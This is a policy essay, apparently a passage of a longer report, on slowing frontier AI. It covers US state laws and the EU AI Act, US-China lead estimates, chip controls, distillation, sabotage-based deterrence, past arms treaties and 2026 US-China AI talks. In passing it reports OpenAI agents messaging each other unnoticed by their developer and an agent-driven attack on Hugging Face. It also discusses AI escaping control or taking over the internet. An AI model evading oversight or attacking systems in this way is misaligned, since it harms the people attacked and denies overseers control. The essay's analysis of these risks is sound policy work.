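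State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies could easily satisfy such laws on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified ones a defence against some lawsuits. Amodei now opposes this kind of protection.

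The European Union's AI Act goes further. It treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Since August 2025, developers have had to test such models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. The power to force a withdrawal resembles the power to block deployment that Amodei wants, but the Act does not limit the pace of automated research.

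American legislators have proposals at both extremes. In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. An industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm.

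### Who gains from the rules

That October draft is the best evidence for people who distrust Anthropic's call for regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. Common Dreams quotes him predicting that the company will keep opposing strong laws in practice. He suggests a fair test, in which someone writes the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, and he argues in the essay that self-regulation alone is not enough because one careless company could endanger everyone.

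Without a law, AI companies that hold back cannot make others do the same. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks rules that only firms with large legal teams can handle would let those firms write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But a start-up would still face the full cost of compliance as soon as it reached the frontier and began to threaten the leaders. A compute quota would be fairer in this respect, because it takes the same share from every frontier company and doesn't require a long argument with a regulator.

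Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut an AI company down. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove the assessors were biased. Officials would find it harder to misuse a compute quota, because auditors can count processors. Limits based on risk assessments therefore target the danger from AI best, but they are easier to abuse than cruder limits that auditors can check.

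Mowshowitz agrees with most of Amodei's principles but doubts they can be enforced. The leading companies already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless someone can act on the results. Amodei's proposal includes a power to block training and internal use, but this would matter only if Congress passed the proposal and an agency set the thresholds and was willing to stop a trillion-dollar company. According to Punto Informatico, the law has a better chance of passing in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could still veto it.

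Even a strict American law would gain limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. Because they learn a great deal from American models, the project thinks they would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. A domestic slowdown could therefore provide roughly the first of the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for, and a second would probably depend on what China did.

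## What states do when rivals will not agree

A government can force its own companies to slow down together, but nobody can force governments to do the same. If the United States limits its AI developers and China doesn't, American officials have to worry about what China will do in the meantime. The two could negotiate. If that fails, a state could act without its rival's agreement, either by staying far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious without being overtaken, or by threatening to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence.

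### The security dilemma

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the fact that states have no central authority to protect them. Each state therefore builds up its own strength, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Its rivals can see the strength but can't be sure of the intention, so they build up too, and everyone may end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because the same model can repair a country's software or attack another's, so a state can hardly prove that its model is only for defence.

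Warnings about rivals' AI came from both the United States and China over one weekend in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei warned in his first essay on pacing that if China took the lead in AI, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger". On Sunday, Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back other countries' innovation. He warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

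Fear of a rival also changes how much danger officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought no one should accept more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of losing control above 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, if they thought the alternative was defeat. In the earlier two-company example, such officials would value racing alone highly and trust the other side little, so neither side would hold back.

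### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

In 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by denying its rivals advanced chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He later explained in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that he expects AI equivalent to a new country of ten million people, each with the ability of a Nobel laureate in every field. He thinks whoever had it would gain economically, scientifically and probably militarily.

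In his 2026 essay, he adds that a lead would let democracies slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens by quoting his claim that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

Restricting a rival's access to chips is the main way for a state to widen its lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Chhabra (2025) had already told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in China's progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since export controls also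 hold back its competitors.

The other measure is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling its models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges of this kind in February 2026, and in September it reported 151 million in a single campaign by Alibaba.

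Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. But a 90% cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic's February total. Resellers also provide access to Claude through foreign proxies. When a model writes software, customers can see its actions even if its reasoning is hidden, then run tests to find out which actions worked. Distillers may therefore find it hardest to copy mathematical reasoning and easiest to copy programming, the ability most useful for automating AI research.

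### How much slowing the lead allows

Suppose China reaches each level of capability L months after the United States. If American developers give up d months of progress while Chinese developers keep their present pace, the lead shrinks to L − d months. If American developers work at a fraction f of their normal pace, they give up 1 − f months of progress every month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − f) months.

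The AI Futures Project estimates L in 2026 at four to eight months, and Epoch AI finds an average of about seven. But Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this difference. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in a November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

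| Estimate of the lead | Months | Left after a six-week delay | A complete stop uses it up in | Half speed uses it up in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, lower figure | 4 | 2.5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 7 | 5.5 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| ChinaTalk, adjusted | 9 | 7.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Amodei, upper figure | 12 | 10.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |

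*Calculated from the formula above, assuming that Chinese developers keep up their present pace whatever American developers do.*

Any of these leads could cover a delay like Anthropic's. Only the largest would cover a full year's stop, and that would use up the entire lead.

Chinese developers probably couldn't keep up their pace if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. They can distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training data for much less a few months later. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

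If the leading country slows down, its followers have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, which implies that Chinese developers on their own would advance at between a third and two thirds of their present speed. Longer delays before public release might set the United States back even less. If distillation is worth six months to China and American companies hold back each model for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new material. ChinaTalk acknowledges that holding models back wouldn't slow progress inside American companies, so it would give more time to prepare for misuse but not for a model that escaped its developer's control.

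Limits on compute would shorten the lead more. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lead is a little over three months per doubling. The AI Futures Project's quota might cut a company's capability research fivefold, which would take about seven and a half months off the lead and leave five and a half. Copying would then reduce the lead further, though it could never put China ahead. ChinaTalk expects restrictions of this sort to use up much of the American lead, but not all of it. That seems plausible, but it depends on how much China learns from American models, and nobody has seen what happens when it can no longer learn from them.

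### Whether anyone would spend it

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Many Americans believe China is about to catch up, whatever the measurements show. They point to its talent, its data and its electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. Qian considers most of these fears mistaken. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 were still there in 2025, and abundant electricity can't replace missing chips. She concludes that the obstacle to slowing down is largely anxiety, which a bigger lead wouldn't relieve.

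If she is right, the strategy could widen the gap and still fail as a middle position, because the United States would keep building its lead and never use it. Some ways of building that lead, such as using AI to improve AI, are also what pacing is supposed to limit. The timing is also a problem. The Indian Express reports that Amodei expects a wider lead over the next three to five years to create more room for negotiating limits. Yet he thinks a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

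A country doesn't need a larger lead before it takes small precautions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that he can't be certain whether they would help or hurt. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, which is longer than any delay American companies have announced. Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the United States is further ahead than Amodei admits, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

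In 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, raised a more basic objection to Amodei's coalition. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so the winner of the race might control nothing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the same gap in Amodei's essay on pacing. Amodei warns there that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it.

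Amodei replies that the risk depends on how people build AI. He believes they can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

Tegmark's objection applies with more force to racing than to using a lead to slow down. In an invented example, a country that races at full speed has an 80% chance of finishing first but only a 50% chance of controlling what it builds, so its chance of winning with a controllable AI is 40%. If it slows down, its chance of finishing first might fall to 60% and its chance of control rise to 80%, which would raise its chance of a controlled victory to 48%. But if the extra time improved its chance of control only to 60%, slowing down would reduce its chance of a controlled victory to 36%. Like every other case for delay,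 the case for using a lead this way depends on how much the extra time would improve safety, which has not been measured.

### How Beijing read the call for pacing

Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and restrictions on it in the same essay, and the Chinese response concentrated on the restrictions. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The newspaper also accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of AI governance altogether, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

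This was propaganda, but Amodei's own reasoning supports part of it. He wants America's lead to be as large as possible, and an agreement to slow down equally would preserve it. An opinion article in The Brussels Times likewise argues that a slowdown by American companies alone would handicap them, while one that included China would freeze the race with America ahead.

The article gives several reasons for China to refuse. China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Chinese models also cost much less than frontier models. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, the American share of usage fell from about 70%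 to about 30% in a year. If China expects its position to improve, now would be the worst time for it to accept a ceiling.

These advantages help China sell AI more than they help it catch up at the frontier. American companies still dominate the expensive part of the market, and power stations don't solve a shortage of chips. However, China may not need to lead at the frontier. Alexander thinks its plan is to follow a year or two behind while it catches up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. Meanwhile, it would put its weaker AI into factories, drones and missiles sooner than the United States does. If so, an American slowdown would help China by giving it more time to install what it already has, even if its best models came no closer to the American ones.

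President Trump refused to slow down for a similar reason, calling the demands to do so a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Each government could therefore cite the other as a reason to continue. Xi Jinping did not agree to a slowdown either when he visited Washington later that month.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade unless China joins a mutual deal, because they think China will never accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. China has a reason to agree to pace itself if that would end the restrictions, but if they stay in force whatever it does, it has a reason to build its own chips. It is hard to use the same controls both to secure a deal and to preserve a lead, because a country that plans to rely on its lead will be reluctant to trade away what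 maintains it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A very large lead might also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want to turn this danger into a source of stability.

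In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider what happens when one state is about to build superintelligence. Every other state is in danger if it loses control of the system, and it can impose its will on them if it keeps control. They argue that rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and can do so by methods ranging from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. A state that understands this will not try to build the system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. They believe it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

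They most want states to fear fully automated AI research. Thousands of copies of one capable AI researcher could work around the clock, and even a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. A rival that seemed close behind could suddenly be helpless, so it might act before then.

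Hendrycks and colleagues reject two alternatives, a voluntary moratorium and a secret American project to win outright. They don't expect a moratorium to hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work. The American project would be visible from space, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

The precedents for sabotage are not very reassuring. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China went on to build the bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which delayed the programme but did not end it. Iran also had far less ability to retaliate than China or the United States would have.

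### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear deterrence is stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, because then nobody gains by striking first. Deterrence by sabotage instead requires each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable, so every improvement in a company's security weakens the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their models from thieves, which would tend to keep saboteurs out too. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

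A nuclear launch is also unmistakable, while progress in AI is gradual and mostly hidden. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. OpenAI failed for months to notice that its agents were exchanging messages, so a foreign intelligence service would have trouble judging how close the company was to superintelligence. Even with perfect information, states might not know when to act. By Anthropic's rating, its model led about a quarter of the company's AI research by August, but nobody has said whether the threshold for acting is 30%, 60% or 100%.

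Mistakes would be common. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service judges any given project correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 projects, it would identify nine of the ten dangerous ones and mistake nine of the 90 harmless ones for dangerous. Half of the resulting attacks would then hit harmless projects, and the victims might retaliate. This is less of a problem for nuclear deterrence, because a state can wait until it has been attacked before it responds, while a saboteur has to act on a forecast.

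Compute is also easier to spread out than the comparison suggests. If an attack has a 90% chance of disabling any one data centre, and the outcomes at each site are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of disabling all ten in a group. A government that feared sabotage could use more sites or hide some of them, and its rival would have to plan a larger attack to keep the threat credible.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these difficulties. They want states to open their data centres to outside scrutiny, build them far from cities, and tell each other in advance which actions would bring which response. Having a range of responses matters because ruining a training run is much less likely to start a war than bombing a building. They would presumably add that the alternative, letting one state reach superintelligence alone, is even more dangerous.

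So far there is little evidence that rivals would act. In 2026, the heads of American AI companies said publicly that AI was starting to build its successors. According to the theory, that should alarm China more than anything else. China's public response was a press conference and some hostile editorials. It may also have acted in secret, which could have gone unnoticed because successful sabotage can look like an ordinary technical failure.

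Although deterrence relies on threats of violence, it could in principle leave room for a middle position. States could develop AI freely for medicine, business and most military uses as long as they stayed below the level of capability that would provoke their rivals. This would work like the capability ceiling that OpenAI's leaders want, except that rival states would police it instead of auditors. *Against racing to AGI* observes that mutual deterrence slows both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. But deterrence would do nothing about disasters below that level, such as a plague made with an ordinary model, and it would give companies a reason to hide their progress from evaluators.

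Deterrence also clashes with the strategy of keeping a lead. Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible so that companies can afford to slow down, but under MAIM a large enough lead invites sabotage. A country that pursued both would need a lead large enough to let its companies slow down but too small to provoke sabotage, and it would not know where its rival sets that limit unless the rival told it. So although deterrence is designed for states that cannot agree, it works much better if they first agree on which projects are intolerable and how each side can check that the other has none.

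## Agreements limited to disasters that rivals both fear

States that reject any general limit on AI can still agree to avoid particular outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades, yet they set up a hotline, scrapped thousands of missiles and signed the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They also signed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke from the start. Rivals can make such agreements without sharing any goals, but some agreements survive distrust much better than others.

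### Common interests and common aversions

In a 1982 article on international cooperation, the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two problems that agreements solve. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to define cheating and provide a way to detect it. In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties want to avoid the same outcome, even if they disagree about what should happen instead. Two ships' captains in a narrow channel may each prefer to hold their course, but neither wants a collision. Once they have a rule about which side to pass on, neither gains by breaking it, so the rule needs little enforcement.

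As with the two AI companies, whether rivals keep a promise without outside enforcement depends on how tempted they are to break it as well as how much they fear the disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, so each extra percentage point of risk counts as a loss of 10. Letting an AI launch its nuclear weapons might save a few minutes in a crisis, which the state values at 1. That isn't worth doing if it raises the chance of accidental war by more than 0.1 percentage points. Building superintelligence first might seem worth 300, and the state would then cheat unless doing so raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 points. Leaders could therefore fear both disasters equally, yet find it easy to keep a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons and hard to keep a promise not to build superintelligence.

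Evidence can turn one kind of dilemma into the other. In this example, if both governments came to believe that a rushed superintelligence had a 50% chance of escaping control, neither would gain by cheating. If one of them thought the chance was 5%, it would still be tempted to cheat.

Rivals can also use a shared fear of disaster as leverage. Each may refuse to give way in the hope that the other will, and nuclear powers have sometimes threatened a disaster they did not want in order to make a rival back down.

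### When there is plenty to share

In a 2018 talk called "Paretotopian Goal Alignment", the engineer K. Eric Drexler offered rivals a more hopeful reason to cooperate. He argued that if AI greatly multiplied the world's resources, a secure share of the larger total would be worth nearly as much as all of it, so fighting for the rest would risk a lot for little gain.

Suppose two equal powers can either share the gains from AI or fight over them. The winner of a fight takes both shares, and the loser keeps half of what it has today. Suppose also that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being, as in Jones's logarithmic case. With no growth to share, a power should fight if its odds of winning are better than even. If resources grow tenfold, it needs an 81% chance of winning to justify fighting, and if they grow a thousandfold, it needs 92%. With γ at 2, where extra wealth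 loses its value faster, it needs a chance above 99.9% for thousandfold growth.

The argument works well for wealth but poorly for military power, because two countries can both become a thousand times richer but can't both become stronger than each other. Each power also needs confidence that the division will last, since a share is worth little if the other side can take it back later. President Trump does not seem to share Drexler's premise. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

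### How four earlier agreements fared

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Regular test messages | Leaders used it in several later crises |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories until 2001 | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the treaty ended in 2019 |
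| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and measurements of the air | Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned chemicals |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. It was a teleprinter link and restricted neither side's weapons. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the USS Liberty, which Israel had attacked, to help the ship rather than to join the fighting. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions in general, because both wanted to prevent a misreading and neither gained anything by letting the line fail.

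The Biological Weapons Convention prohibited far more but had no system for checking compliance. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders thought the weapons were valuable and apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Within about two years of signing, they had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

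Inspectors could check much more under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because missiles are large and come from a few known factories. American inspectors lived beside a plant at Votkinsk in Russia and examined what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. One permitted Soviet missile had a first stage very similar to that of a banned one, so the Americans used an X-ray machine that showed enough of a container's contents to tell the two apart without opening it.

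The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles in large numbers. The treaty lasted three decades but ended after its inspections had stopped and a strong third party had emerged.

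The Montreal Protocol dealt with a threat that had become visible in 1985, when scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chemical companies expected to have substitutes, members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Atmospheric measurements also provided a check that no government controlled. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

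The rivals shared a fear in all four cases, including the one that failed. The Soviet Union did not want a plague to reach its own cities any more than other countries did, but it had no reason to think that others would catch it cheating and no substitute for a weapon it valued. The hotline needed no inspections because nobody wanted to cheat. The other successful agreements made cheating visible, and Montreal also made it expensive and mostly unnecessary.

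AI combines features of several of these cases. Chips resemble missiles because a few factories make them and inspectors can count them. Algorithms and model weights are more like pathogens, which a few people can keep and copy in a small laboratory.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have stayed close to the hotline end of this range. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no means of verification, and neither side seems likely to let foreigners inspect its launch systems. By Stein's reasoning, the promise may not need verification, because neither country would gain much by breaking it.

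In September 2026, Chinese and American negotiators, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade consultations. They had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

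The official American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say almost the same thing, but the American text calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump thought Xi liked the new term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

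An incident channel is useful only if both sides know what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an alert might follow when an autonomous AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thinks news of any incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

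Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls than Chan's. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, whereas Chan's probably would not have. Frequent calls about minor cases would give officials practice and show each government what the other's systems are doing. They would also expose embarrassing failures to a rival, which gives both sides a reason to prefer Chan's higher threshold.

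Triolo points out that before governments can warn each other about serious AI incidents, each would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report them. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most such incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the reports go to the state government. Even a strict rule can't help while the developer is unaware of its role in an incident. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government could have concluded during those nine days that the United States had attacked it.

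A hotline also works only if someone answers it. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

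### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is much less clear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account said that both countries should keep AI under human control but named no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm every strike.

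The temptation to cheat on an agreement grows as the decisions it covers get smaller and faster. A state gains very little by handing a nuclear launch to a machine, but it could win a battle by letting drones choose targets without waiting for an operator, especially if the enemy is jamming the radio link. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The United States announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. In Stein's terms, human control of nuclear weapons is mostly a matter of common aversion, but human control of drones is closer to a prisoner's dilemma and would need inspections.

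Trump also announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" for AI, without saying what they would contain or when they would apply, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports. In a speech before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

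The September texts promised a second round of the dialogue in November, and it was due on the 27th, according to UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

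None of this slows AI development, and neither leader has offered to slow it. After the September summit, covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the agreement on military AI has "nothing to do with competition", in which he says the United States must stay ahead.

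The timing lends his view some support. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips on 16 November, and China threatened to retaliate, yet the leaders still met three days later and promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes this largely to personal rapport and notes that they announced no major breakthrough. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal will test the improved relationship. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. That understanding could matter more than the channel itself, since a government that fears the dangers of rushing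 to superintelligence is less tempted to do it.

### China's documents and the wider efforts

Chinese policy documents describe some of the same dangers that worry American researchers. Technical bodies under China's internet regulator publish an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing a loss of human control one of its principles and warned that AI could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework guides Chinese companies and officials and doesn't bind Beijing to other states, but it is evidence that Chinese officials are aware of these dangers.

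In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In its AI Action Plan, published the same week, the American government instructed officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The two countries have opposing interests in who leads a broad organisation, a question that a bilateral phone line does not raise.

Britain hopes to go further when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a safety "pact" on common standards ready for a summit in Manchester that November, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico. One official compares the approach to a coalition of the willing. But the pact would have little effect unless America and China agreed to it, and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

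### Proposals for a binding limit

Some researchers think warnings and statements are far from enough. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ranked responses to the danger of misaligned AI by how much political will they require. His Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement that removes most of the pressure to race and allows perhaps ten years of slower, safer development. The AI Futures Project uses the same label for its own proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A".

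The parties to a ten-year agreement have to plan for its end. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year while a limit held down training, developers would have about a thousand times as much computing power at the end as at the beginning. The rush to use it could be far larger than the one that could follow a domestic quota. To avoid this, the parties would need to raise the limit gradually or restrict chip production as well.

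MIRI proposes stopping development instead of slowing it. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. That limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk, and about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 required. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under supervision, and people could keep using existing AI systems.

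The draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Members would prohibit research that moved towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. If a country refused to comply, they could impose sanctions and ultimately use sabotage or force. The treaty would therefore rest partly on the same threats as deterrence, but with agreed limits and inspectors to identify violations.

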